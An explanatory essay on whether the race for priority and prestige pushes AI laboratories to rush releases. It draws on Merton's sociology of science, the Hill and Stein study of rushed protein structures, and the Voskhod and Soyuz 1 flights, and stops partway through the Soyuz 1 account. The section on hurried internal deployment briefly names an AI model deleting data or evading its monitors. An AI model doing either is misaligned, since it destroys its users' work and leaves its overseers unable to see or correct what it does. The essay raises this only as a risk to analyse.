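# Prestige, priority races and public demonstrations in AI release decisions

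## Why being first and being seen matter when a laboratory decides to release

AI laboratories, the companies and institutes that train large AI models, largely decide for themselves when to announce a new capability, when to show it and when to let outsiders use it. Their timing depends on the state of the model, safety test results, the price of computing and the prospect of sales, among other things. It may also depend on prestige, meaning a laboratory's standing with peers, recruits, the public or governments, as distinct from its revenue. The question is whether the wish to be first, and to be seen to be first, changes the timing, and whether people are less safe when it does. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution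 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began the effort on hearing rumours that a competitor's models had solved a major problem.

Sociologists and philosophers were studying the wish to be first long before AI laboratories existed, and their vocabulary is useful here. Priority is recognition as the first to make or publish a discovery. In a priority race, two or more parties work on the same result, and each gains by publishing first. Those who lose the race say they have been scooped.

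### Merton on priority disputes

The Columbia University sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of priority disputes in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He observed that for three centuries leading scientists had quarrelled, often bitterly, over who found what. He rejected vanity as the explanation, partly because the quarrels involved modest people and bystanders with nothing to gain. In the eighteenth-century dispute over who discovered that water is a compound, two of the principals were the shy Henry Cavendish and the unassertive James Watt, and other scientists drew them into the fight. Those scientists were indignant on somebody else's behalf, as people are when they think someone has broken a rule.

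Merton derived the rule from the purpose of scientific work. Scientists are supposed to add to knowledge, so they prize originality in one another. But a discovery counts as a contribution only once the discoverer has published it, and from then on anyone may use it freely. The discoverer keeps only the recognition for having made it, which colleagues give as a reward. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, list the forms of reward that Merton had in mind: a law or unit named after the discoverer, a Nobel Prize, a seat in an academy, a place in the history books. Someone who believes they made a discovery first will therefore see a rival's claim as something close to theft. Such disputes would arise even without personal vanity, though vanity may make them worse.

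Merton's account of Charles Darwin shows that scientists can also be ashamed of wanting credit. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay setting out natural selection, the theory Darwin had worked on for some twenty years without publishing. Darwin was distressed at the prospect of losing his claim to originality, and ashamed of the distress. He wrote to a friend that it was miserable of him to care about priority at all. Merton attributed both feelings to the institution of science. Scientists teach one another to value originality, but also to acknowledge their debts to predecessors and make little of their own merit. A scientist who has absorbed both lessons wants credit but must not be seen to want it. Darwin's friends resolved the matter by having papers by both men read at the same meeting.

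The same pressure also leads some researchers to misconduct, because colleagues reserve their highest rewards for originality and few people can produce original work on demand. Merton traced fraud, plagiarism and false accusations of plagiarism to this pressure, though he thought outright fraud was rare. The essay *Merton's sociology of science* describes his view that the reward system drives scientific change, with misconduct as a recurring by-product. Because these incentives act on everybody in a field, his theory predicts that ordinarily decent people will often rush and compete aggressively. If the theory carries over to AI laboratories, the incentives could move a release date even when nobody there is reckless.

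### Several finders, one famous name

Priority matters more because other people are usually close to making the same discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed to thousands of cases in which scientists working independently had made similar discoveries, sometimes almost at the same moment. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He noted that many people had arrived at this idea independently, including Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

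A scientist who has nearly solved a ripe problem has reason to fear a scoop, since others are probably close too. Waiting hurts the discoverer but often does little harm to everyone else. If a second team would publish the same result within months, the first team's caution delays the result only by those months, but that team may lose all the credit. The private incentive to hurry can therefore be far larger than the public benefit.

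Credit does not always go to whoever was first. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists receive too much credit and obscure ones too little. Readers of a joint paper remember the name they already know, and when scientists make the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually gets the main recognition. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given." One physicist recalled that, when he was unknown, it irritated him to see a famous colleague get the credit for something he had also worked out. Now that he was famous himself, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

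The laureates' testimony has some weight because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. Merton also cited a survey of American physicists in which Nobel laureates had a visibility score of 85 among their colleagues and physicists without awards had a score of 17. The survey measured the visibility of a whole career, so it cannot show that readers treat two equal papers unequally. Merton's anecdote about Lord Rayleigh is closer to showing that. Rayleigh's name had somehow been left off a manuscript, and a committee of the British Association rejected the paper as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they decided it had merit.

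Merton also saw a use in the effect. Scientists cannot read everything (by one estimate he cites, a chemist reads about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals), so they use reputation as a filter, and a result under a well-known name spreads faster. Reputation also brings resources, because funders give more to centres that have already shown excellence and the best students want to study there. If recruits and governments judge AI laboratories in the same way, one spectacular result may benefit a laboratory beyond the value of the result itself, by improving the reception of the next one and attracting people who can produce it. A lesser-known laboratory would have a different reason to hurry. It would need to be clearly ahead, because the more famous laboratory would probably get the credit if both reached a result at about the same time.

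Being seen to be first is therefore different from being first. Rubin and Schneider give the example of the checkerboard model of residential segregation, which social scientists call the Schelling model after the economist Thomas Schelling. James Sakoda had published a more general version one issue earlier in the same journal as Schelling, based on his dissertation from twenty years before. Nobody cheated, but Schelling went on to write an accessible book, and he got the credit because people cited the name they knew.

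### The case for paying only the winner

Philosophers have given two defenses of a rule that gives everything to the first finder and nothing to the runner-up, however close, even though it looks harsh and rather wasteful.

Rewarding priority encourages disclosure, because a scientist who can earn credit only by publishing first has a reason to publish soon. Once the work is out, others can check it and build on it. Rubin and Schneider mention formal models by Remco Heesen of how credit encourages scientists to publish early and share intermediate results.

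The other ground is the division of labour. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher raised the problem that what is reasonable for each scientist may be bad for the community, because if all of them follow the evidence to the most promising approach, nobody works on the others. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the priority rule is especially well suited to correcting this. Suppose, for example, that nine scientists want to solve a problem and that there are two approaches, of which at most one can work. The popular approach has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one, the unlikely approach has a 30 per cent chance, and anyone who works on the right one will eventually succeed. If each scientist joins the approach most likely to be right, all nine take the popular one and the community has a 60 per cent chance of a solution.

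If only the first to find the solution is rewarded, each scientist has to ask how likely they are to win. When nine equal competitors all work on the popular approach, which has a 60 per cent chance of success, each has a little under a 7 per cent chance of winning. Someone who moves alone to the unlikely approach has a 30 per cent chance. Others follow until six are working on the popular approach and three on the unlikely one, at which point everyone has a 10 per cent chance and nobody gains by moving. The scientists' desire for glory has raised the community's chance of a solution from 60 to 90 per cent, because people are now working on both approaches.

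The result depends on what the scientists know, which in the example is how many colleagues have chosen each approach and how likely each approach is to work. On a project page also titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models are too fragile to show that the priority rule secures the best division of labour. Rubin and Schneider object that in Strevens's model the community automatically gives the prize to the winner, whereas in practice individual scientists assign credit according to what they happen to hear, so well-connected people collect more of it. They also cite work by Felipe Romero on a drawback of the rule, which is that it gives scientists little reason to repeat one another's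 experiments.

Gross (1998), in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, argues that there is no objective moment of discovery. In his view, discovery is a judgement that scientists make afterwards, when they read the articles and apply their shared rules about what counts. His example is the dispute between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over TRF, a brain hormone. If Gross is right, claimants can work faster, but they can also try to influence the judgement by choosing what to claim, how to word it and when to announce it.

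How far this applies to AI depends on the achievement. A mathematics prize problem with an official statement has a fairly clear criterion for success, especially when the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. There is no such criterion for "the first AI that can do a scientist's job", so the laboratory that makes the most convincing public claim has a good chance of getting its own definition adopted.

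### What a laboratory decides, and when

What people call "releasing" a model involves at least six decisions, which can be made far apart or in an unexpected order. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a model that began training on 28 August, started work on open problems on 1 September and provided material for an announcement on 8 September, when it was still in training and had not been released to the public.

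Before a laboratory has a model to release, it decides when to begin training, how much computing power to use and which abilities to aim for. A priority race could lead it to start earlier. The wish to show off would more likely affect the choice of abilities, since some skills bring more public scores and headlines than others. Declining gracefully when the model does not know the answer, for example, brings very few.

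Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the laboratory, before or without release. Outsiders see little of it, so the desire to showcase a model should have almost no direct influence on it, but the desire to be first could have a great deal. If the model can find the proof or design the next experiment, each day it goes unused while staff test it gives rivals another day to finish first.

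An announcement is a public statement that a capability exists, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory can use it. Its date is the easiest of all the dates to move, because an announcement needs only a text and some evidence and can go out within hours of a rumour. It also claims priority without giving users access to the model. The desire for priority should therefore affect announcement dates first and most strongly, and a hurried announcement is by itself weak evidence that the same laboratory would hurry a release.

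In a demonstration, the maker shows its technology to an audience under conditions it has arranged. The date is often set before the technology is ready, to coincide with a conference or developers' day or to upstage a rival's launch. Engineers may then meet the date by narrowing those conditions until the technology works on stage.

Release makes a model available outside the laboratory, either to everyone or to a chosen group. Prestige can be a reason to release a model or to delay it. Being first with a working product brings attention, and no demonstration is as persuasive as one people can try themselves. But users also find faults in public, so a laboratory that cares about its reputation has a reason to wait until the model has fewer of them. Withholding a model can also advertise its abilities, if the laboratory says the model is too powerful to release.

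Last, the laboratory decides what to put in the system card and when to publish it. The card, which some call a model card, reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A laboratory in a hurry might write a thin card or publish it after the launch. One that wants to show off its model might include too much on capability scores and too little on its failures. Rivalry might also improve the card, if laboratories competed for the respect of safety researchers, who read these documents closely.

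### Four routes to harm

Rushing a release is not harmful in itself, so if prestige makes AI less safe, it must do so through some mechanism. Four mechanisms are plausible, and each would leave different evidence.

The most familiar effect of racing is less safety testing. Before release, the laboratory or outsiders check a model for dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour, which takes time, and a race leaves less of it. A shorter interval between finishing a model and releasing it is ambiguous evidence of reduced testing, since testers also get faster as they automate their work. Better evidence would be a testing plan that managers cut after a rival's announcement, or testers who say that they ran out of time. The best evidence would be a fault that emerged after release and that the abandoned tests would have caught. Structural biology is one of the few fields in which researchers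 have measured how racing affects the quality of work.

Unchecked claims can do harm even when no model is released. Investors, officials and other researchers act on what laboratories say their systems can do, so overstating a capability misleads them just as understating it does. Evidence of such claims would include corrections, withdrawn results and demonstrations that nobody can reproduce, especially if they cluster around rivals' launch dates. In Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes a rush among AI mathematics start-ups to announce results that they often have not checked or put in context correctly. Litt also thinks that most of those results are correct but not very interesting, which suggests that the harm in mathematics so far is mainly distraction. A proof in Lean removes most doubt about a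 result's correctness, but it does not show whether the result is new or whose ideas it rests on.

A third route is that publicity reveals capabilities to rivals. Even if an announcement discloses no method, competitors who learn that something is possible can decide where to direct their computing. A rumour can have the same effect. Showing this requires dated evidence that a rival changed course after the news, preferably with its own account of why. OpenAI has given such an account of its Navier–Stokes effort, although it cites a jump in its own model's performance as well as the rumour. The effect is generally hard to establish because several laboratories may have been close to the same discovery anyway, in which case the announcement may have changed little beyond the order in which they finished. The harm also depends on the capability, since a rival's faster progress in finding software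 vulnerabilities might endanger people directly, unlike faster progress on fluid equations.

Hurried internal deployment is the hardest to observe. A model that writes code or runs experiments inside a laboratory can do damage by deleting data or evading its monitors, and people outside learn of it only if the laboratory tells them. The evidence would be logs and incident reports showing when staff first gave the model real work, when the first safety checks took place, and what went wrong in between. Speed alone does not prove that a laboratory neglected safety. OpenAI put its new model to work within four days of the date it gives for the start of training, but it calls the effort an evaluation and says it kept the same monitoring and isolation as in all its tests of frontier models.

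In each of these cases, prestige and a race for customers would produce roughly the same pattern, so dates alone cannot distinguish the two motives.

### Where a company is unlike a scientist

Merton's theory is about individuals who earn recognition by sharing their discoveries, which companies mostly do not do. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, and that the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year later. The mathematician Jim Portegies blames commercial interest for such secrecy. The secrecy weakens the best argument for the priority rule, which is that scientists must disclose their discoveries to get credit, so the race to be first speeds up the sharing of knowledge. A company that can get credit for an announcement while keeping its method secret still has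 an incentive to hurry, but the public benefits much less.

The division-of-labour argument also applies poorly to AI laboratories. In the toy example, the nine scientists are equals, and crowding drives them away from an approach. But a large laboratory that hears a rival is close to a result can, unlike a single scientist, put thousands of AI agents on the same problem and try to finish first. News of a rival's progress may then draw effort towards a problem that someone is about to solve, the opposite of what Kitcher and Strevens hoped for.

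Scientists and AI laboratories also seek recognition from different audiences. Scientists win it from colleagues who can read the work and who punish boasting. A laboratory's audience includes investors, journalists and ministers, few of whom can check a technical claim, and the norm of humility that tormented Darwin has little influence on a press office. People within a company also want different things. Its researchers may want the credit that Merton described, while its executives want customers and its safety staff want more time, and they settle the release date by bargaining. Merton's account probably applies with little change to the individual researchers, many of whom trained as academics and still publish under their own names, but it is a weaker guide to what the company does with their results.

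## Protein structures: how racing to publish lowered quality

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Structural biologists work out these shapes and compete to be the first to publish each one. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the field to test whether racing for priority makes scientific work worse. Structural biologists have an objective way to score how carefully someone did a piece of work, which makes the question easier to answer there than in economics or mathematics, where no such score exists.

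### How to grade a protein structure

Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven entries and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Most journals will not publish a structure until it is in the archive, so the archive holds nearly every solved structure, including many that never appeared in a journal.

Most of these structures come from X-ray crystallography. A team grows the protein into a crystal, largely by trial and error, and fires X-rays through it. The X-rays scatter into a pattern of spots, and the team builds a model of the atoms and adjusts it to fit the pattern. With more time, the team can grow a better crystal, which gives sharper data, and keep adjusting the model to improve the fit, but the scientists themselves decide when the model is good enough.

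Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality into one index. Resolution is the finest detail in the X-ray data, in angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 angstroms, individual atoms are visible, and above 4, their individual positions are meaningless. R-free measures how far the finished model departs from about a tenth of the data, which the team sets aside while building it. A perfect fit scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63. Ramachandran outliers are places where the modelled protein's backbone bends at an angle that real proteins seldom take, which usually indicates a mistake by the scientist. The archive's software calculates or checks all three measures, so scientists cannot inflate their own scores.

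Hill and Stein also needed a measure of how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted the structure's citation rank from facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism, the gene and the number of papers already written about it, and they call this prediction the project's potential. They could not use the citations a structure later received, because careful work may attract more of them. Potential is a rough measure, explaining only about 18 per cent of the variation in actual citation rank.

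They counted a structure as part of a priority race if a rival had already deposited the same or a nearly identical protein by the time the winning team released its version. They measured completion time from the day a team collected its X-ray data to the day it deposited the structure. This leaves out growing the crystal, often the slowest stage, and they treat their timing results more cautiously than the others.

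### Important proteins, worse structures

The main comparison covers 16,215 structures by scientists in universities and companies, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein found that proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race than those at the 10th, on a base of about 6 per cent. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter if quality followed a bell curve.

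A loss on this scale can matter for drug design. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but chemists need more precision to design a drug that fits it. By one published rule of thumb, they need a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or less. About 35 per cent of the structures miss the first threshold and 45 per cent miss the second. Hill and Stein found that fewer drugs target the poorer structures, with a drop near both thresholds. This may be partly because companies go back and improve the structures they care about.

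Larger proteins tend to have worse structures, so Hill and Stein adjusted for size to test whether important proteins are harder to solve. The link between potential and quality weakened by only about 10 per cent. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose glamorous projects. A quality gap of about half a standard deviation remained, though the difference in completion time was no longer statistically significant.

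### Scientists with less to gain from priority

The best evidence that competition is responsible for the lower quality comes from scientists who have less reason to compete. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded consortia called structural genomics groups have solved protein structures in bulk to map the range of protein shapes. Their staff's job is to deposit structures, and they published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures in the sample, compared with 83 per cent for everyone else.

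Ordinary laboratories and the genomics groups did about equally good work on unimportant proteins, but as a protein's potential rose, quality fell much faster in the ordinary laboratories. If important proteins were simply harder, quality should have fallen by about the same amount in both. Hill and Stein took the difference between the two slopes as the effect of competition. By that measure, competition makes high-potential structures 0.4 standard deviations worse than low-potential ones and brings them out more than four months sooner. The genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins.

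Quality also fell with potential in the genomics groups, but less steeply. These groups may race a little too, in which case 0.4 is too low. Or important proteins may be harder to solve in ways that size does not capture, in which case the subtraction correctly removes that difficulty. The method assumes that any hidden difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally, which could be wrong because the genomics groups worked on smaller, less studied proteins and organised their work differently.

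The genomics groups were also much faster, averaging 0.6 years from data to deposit against 1.7 for the others, largely because they often did not write a paper. Their structures were no worse. A short completion time is therefore a poor sign of careless work unless one knows how long that kind of laboratory normally takes.

A more direct test gave a weaker result. Structures in the races that Hill and Stein could identify scored only 0.018 standard deviations below the rest, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They attribute this to measurement, because scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not there is one, and the archive records only actual rivals. They therefore relied on the fact that human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and a difference of that size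 is associated with work that is about two months quicker and 0.2 standard deviations worse. This measures the effect of competition only if human proteins do not differ in quality for any other reason. Hill and Stein checked one possible reason, complexity, and found that human proteins are if anything slightly simpler.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists about imaginary projects. Those who read that their results would probably appear in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72 per cent, against 57 per cent for those who expected a middling journal. Biologists who read that a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. The threat of a rival also lowered a score for pre-submission checks, but only by 3.4 per cent. The online appendix reports that only two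 of the six checks, running additional experiments and proofreading, fell significantly on their own. Unlike the archive data, the experiment has random assignment, but it records what scientists say they would do, and they may not want to admit to cutting corners.

### Solving the same protein twice

Later work can improve a rushed structure. Hill and Stein looked for later structures of each protein and found that the best of them closed about three-quarters of the quality gap between the original work and what the genomics groups would probably have produced, so the main long-run loss is money and time.

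Later scientists usually cannot improve a published structure by building on it. Suppose a biologist could reach a resolution of 2.5 angstroms with a year's work but stops after six months at 3.0. Anyone who wants the better version must grow a new crystal, collect new data and spend the full year, so the two projects take eighteen months in total instead of twelve. Some kinds of research avoid this problem. If a naturalist publishes a survey of 350 bird species instead of 700, someone else can add the other 350 without repeating any work.

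Hill and Stein estimated the total cost by multiplying the number of repeat structures by the cost of solving one. Their strictest count, 18,963 structures, includes only repeats that improved on the original in full, and their loosest, 54,816, includes every repeat. At their preferred cost of $120,000 per structure, the total since 1971 is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. Using unit costs from $80,000 to $160,000 widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

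The upper figures probably overstate the damage, because they include repeats that were no better than the original, which scientists may have made for other reasons. Even some of the real improvements may owe more to better equipment than to a hasty first attempt. But the estimate leaves out the cost of delay. The average wait for an improved version was 3.1 years, which could delay drug design. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of competition, such as harder work and earlier disclosure. Hill and Stein do not claim to know how much competition would be best.

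### When to stop working

The study's model has two scientists with the same idea, and neither can see the other's progress. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project and, if it starts, how long to work on it before publishing. Each extra month improves the work by less than the month before and gives the rival another month to publish first.

A scientist with no rival should keep working until the percentage gain in quality from waiting falls to the rate at which she discounts the future. With a rival, she also risks losing part of the credit by waiting, so she stops earlier, while the work is still improving quickly. She stops earlier still if a rival is more likely to exist, if the two probably began at about the same time or if the loser gets a much smaller share of the credit. Both scientists invest more in important problems, so each is most likely to have a rival on those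 problems. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush their work most on the most important questions. Hill and Stein show in the appendix that someone who cared only about the knowledge, not who produced it, would stop at the same point as the scientist with no rival.

A simplified example illustrates the trade-off. It is not Hill and Stein's own calculation. Let the quality of the work after time m be Q(m) = 1 − e^(−m), which starts at 0 and approaches 1. The rival finishes at a rate λ, which means that she takes 1/λ units of time on average and is equally likely to finish at any moment if she has not done so already. The chance that she is still working at time m is e^(−λm). If the loser gets nothing and waiting has no other cost, the expected reward is

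e^(−λm) × (1 − e^(−m)).

Waiting a moment longer raises quality at a proportional rate of e^(−m)/(1 − e^(−m)) and lowers the chance of winning at a proportional rate of λ. The best time to stop is when the two rates are equal, which gives a quality of 1/(1 + λ). Against a slow rival, with λ = 0.1, the scientist works for about 2.4 units of time and reaches a quality of 0.91. Against a fast one, with λ = 1, she stops after about 0.7 units at a quality of 0.5, half the maximum, and still has only an even chance of winning.

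Now suppose that the loser keeps 20 per cent of the credit. The expected reward becomes (1 − e^(−m)) × (0.2 + 0.8e^(−λm)), and at λ = 1 the best stopping point gives a quality of 0.625. Finishing second loses less credit, so it is worth taking longer.

The rival in this example does not react, but in Hill and Stein's model she reasons the same way, so both scientists hurry. Since they are alike, each still has an even chance of finishing first if both are in the race. The only effect of hurrying is that the result is worse and arrives sooner. Crystallographers once had a custom that prevented this. When someone announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left them to solve its structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

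Hill and Stein cite another model, by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in which researchers choose their sample sizes. Larger studies take longer, so competition for priority leads researchers to run smaller ones, which makes their findings less reliable. The mechanism is much the same, but it applies to any science that depends on sample size, including fields where nobody grades the results as crystallographers do. Readers in those fields may be unable to tell that a finding came from a rushed study.

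### What losing costs, and what scientists think it costs

The model and the example both depend heavily on how much credit the loser keeps. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this credit using the same archive. Deposits stay confidential until publication, so if two teams have both deposited the same protein before either publishes, the loser must have finished without seeing the winner's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

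In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures of an enzyme complex a week apart in 2013. Irvine's came out two months before Leiden's. The Leiden scientists were still waiting for their manuscript to be reviewed when they learned that they had been beaten. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a specialist journal and received 39.

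Across all the races, 88 per cent of winning projects were published, and scooped projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be. Scooped projects were also about 20 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations. The loser therefore got about 44 per cent of the pair's citations, whereas economists had usually assumed that the winner gets everything. Most of the citation loss seems to come from journal editors' decisions, because the gap between papers in the same journal was only about 4 per cent. Winners came slightly more often from top universities, but adjusting for differences between teams hardly changed the results.

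These figures describe teams scooped late, after they had deposited their structures. Teams scooped before depositing took 1.4 years longer to finish, often because they added more structures or studied what the protein does, and their citation gap was 28 per cent. Being scooped also reduced citations to scientists' other work over the next five years, by 20 per cent overall and by 34 per cent for novices.

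Reputation also affected citations, as Merton's Matthew effect would suggest. A well-known team that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, while an obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent.

Hill and Stein then surveyed 822 structural biologists about a promising project that a rival might scoop between submission and publication. The table compares the biologists' answers with actual outcomes, both across the whole archive and in the cases most like the survey's, where the stakes were high and the project was scooped early.

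| | Biologists' estimate | Whole archive | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

The biologists were too pessimistic on every measure. Some of the gap in the top row may arise because they defined being scooped more broadly, since a rival can publish something damaging without solving the same protein. But the question about citations was quite specific. The biologists expected the scooped paper to receive 41 citations for every 100 that the winner received, and the estimate from the archive is about 79.

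In the simplified example, with λ = 1, a loser's share of 41 per cent gives a quality of about 0.85, while a share of 79 per cent gives the scientist no reason to hurry. This suggests that much of the hurry comes from an exaggerated fear of losing, and that accurate information about what happens to losers could improve quality even if the rewards stayed the same. It does not prove that the hurry is irrational, because citations are only part of what a scientist wants.

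### From protein structures to AI models

Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in other fields where researchers agree on which projects are valuable, coming second carries a real penalty, and extra time reliably improves the work. They also asked researchers in other sciences, from ecology to optics, about their imaginary projects, and the 8,237 complete responses suggest that scientists generally hurry when they expect a rival. Structural biologists associated important projects with competition more strongly than other scientists did, so the quality loss on important work is probably smaller in other fields.

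AI laboratories largely agree on which achievements are impressive, and those competing to prove a famous theorem are in a similar position to two teams working on one protein. Extra time may not have the same effect on safety testing, however. Another month of work on a crystal structure improves it fairly predictably, but testers may find a model's worst fault on the first day or never. Cutting a month of testing may therefore do no harm or a great deal, and the laboratory will not know which when it decides. No comparable survey has asked AI executives how close they think their rivals are. If they misjudge their rivals as badly as the biologists did, some of them are cutting work short to beat a competitor who is far from finishing.

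Protein structures and AI models differ most in what happens after a mistake. A poor protein structure stays in an archive until somebody solves it again, which costs about $120,000, and most of the lost quality is eventually recovered. A company can correct or withdraw a model on its own servers much faster than a biologist can grow a new crystal. But it cannot undo what people have already done with the model, such as breaking into a computer network, and some of the people harmed may never have used the model. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it also cannot recall the copies.

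## Voskhod and Soyuz 1: crewed flights scheduled for national prestige

The Soviet space programme of the 1960s had no customers, and it sent people into orbit partly to prepare for flights to the Moon and partly to show the world that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States. Voskhod 1, in October 1964, was valuable almost entirely as a demonstration, and its crew returned safely. Soyuz 1, in April 1967, had more of an engineering purpose, but its pilot, Vladimir Komarov, died on the flight, and historians still disagree about how far political pressure was to blame.

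### Three men in a one-man capsule

By early 1964 six Soviet cosmonauts had flown, each alone in a spherical capsule called Vostok. NASA was preparing Gemini, a ship that would carry two astronauts for up to two weeks and could change its orbit. The Soviet equivalent, Soyuz, was running late. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history published by NASA, describes how the Soviets decided to put three men into a Vostok before Gemini could carry two, and renamed it Voskhod so that it would pass for a new ship. The government gave Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, less than five months to prepare the flight, which he wrote would "maintain the preeminence of the Soviet Union" in rocketry.

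A Vostok pilot wore a pressure suit and sat in an ejection seat. Three men in suits would not fit in Voskhod, so the designers removed both the suits and the ejection seats. The ejection seat had been the pilot's way out if the rocket failed at launch. Korolev had ordered a rocket-powered escape system to replace it, but he went ahead before the new system was ready. His bureau's design document called it "difficult" to rescue the crew in the first 25 to 44 seconds of flight; Siddiqi thinks "impossible" would have been more accurate. The engineers did add a spare braking engine. They also added a rocket to soften the landing, because the crew now had to stay inside the capsule until it hit the ground.

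Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the designers, later recalled that he and his colleagues had called the idea unsafe and wanted to wait for Soyuz. Korolev persuaded them by offering one of the three seats to an engineer from the bureau. "Well, that was a very seductive offer," said Feoktistov, who got the seat. He flew with Komarov, the commander, and Boris Yegorov, a doctor.

It is unclear who thought of the flight, and the usual picture of politicians forcing stunts on a reluctant engineer is too simple. Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin, remembered the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordering it by telephone. Nikolai Kamanin, the Air Force general in charge of cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary at the time that Korolev was bewildered by an order he had received, but did not say who gave it. Khrushchev's son blamed Korolev, who he thought wanted to stay first for as long as he could. Siddiqi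 thinks that somebody in the party or government probably did give an order, but finds the evidence that it came from Khrushchev weak and points out that Korolev himself had an "almost pathological desire to be first".

Korolev still tested the ship despite the hurry. On 6 September his team dropped an old Vostok capsule, borrowed from the bureau's museum, to try out the new landing system. The parachute hatch failed to open and the capsule smashed into the ground. The engineers redesigned the circuit that opened the hatch, and a second drop succeeded on 5 October. An uncrewed Voskhod then flew for a day and landed safely. The crew took off on 12 October, two months behind schedule, and returned unhurt a day later.

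Siddiqi judges that the Voskhod project disrupted the Soviet crewed programme for two years, because the bureau put Soyuz aside to work on it. Aleksei Leonov walked in space on the second Voskhod flight, in March 1965, but no cosmonaut flew again for more than two years. NASA flew ten Gemini crews in that time, and the delay helped it overtake the Soviet programme, whose lead Voskhod was meant to preserve.

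### Three uncrewed failures

Korolev died in 1966 and Mishin took over the bureau. He launched or tried to launch three uncrewed Soyuz ships, and all three attempts went badly. The NASA history gives the details.

The first ship, in November 1966, lost most of its manoeuvring fuel within fifteen minutes. Controllers eventually got it to descend, but it overshot Soviet territory towards China and its self-destruct charge blew it up. In December the second ship's rocket shut down on the pad. About twenty-seven minutes later, as workers gathered round the rocket, the escape system fired and set it alight. The explosion destroyed the pad and killed an army major. The third ship, in February 1967, reached orbit, had trouble with its steering and came down on the frozen Aral Sea, where it sank through the ice. Divers recovered it, and engineers found a 30 by 10 millimetre hole in the bottom, caused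 by a badly fitted plug in the heat shield. Soyuz crews would not be wearing pressure suits during descent, so the loss of air would have killed anyone on board.

Mishin's bureau nevertheless planned a far more ambitious next flight. Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, and three more cosmonauts would follow a day later in Soyuz 2. The ships would dock, which no two crewed ships had done before. Two of the Soyuz 2 crew would then spacewalk to Soyuz 1 and return to Earth with Komarov. The transfer was a rehearsal for a Moon landing, so the flight had technical value as well as being a spectacle.

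Siddiqi returned to the mission in The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, this time using recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground. When Mishin consulted the designers in February and March, most recommended going straight to a crewed flight, although Siddiqi writes that an outsider would have expected another uncrewed one. They did so partly because many officials thought a pilot could have saved the first uncrewed ship and corrected the third's steering trouble by hand. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the strengthened heat shield needed more testing.

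On 14 April engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships, and the commission in charge of the flight decided to start fuelling the rockets. Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he lacked his usual confidence but had "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch".

### The flight and the parachute

Soyuz 1 took off before dawn on 23 April with Komarov aboard. One of its two solar panels failed to open, and exhaust or condensation had clouded a sensor that the ship needed to orient itself by the Sun and stars. According to The Space Review, the remaining panel supplied at most 14 amperes, but the ship needed at least 23. Mission managers cancelled Soyuz 2. Two of its cosmonauts were bitterly disappointed and complained of "excessive caution and indecisiveness".

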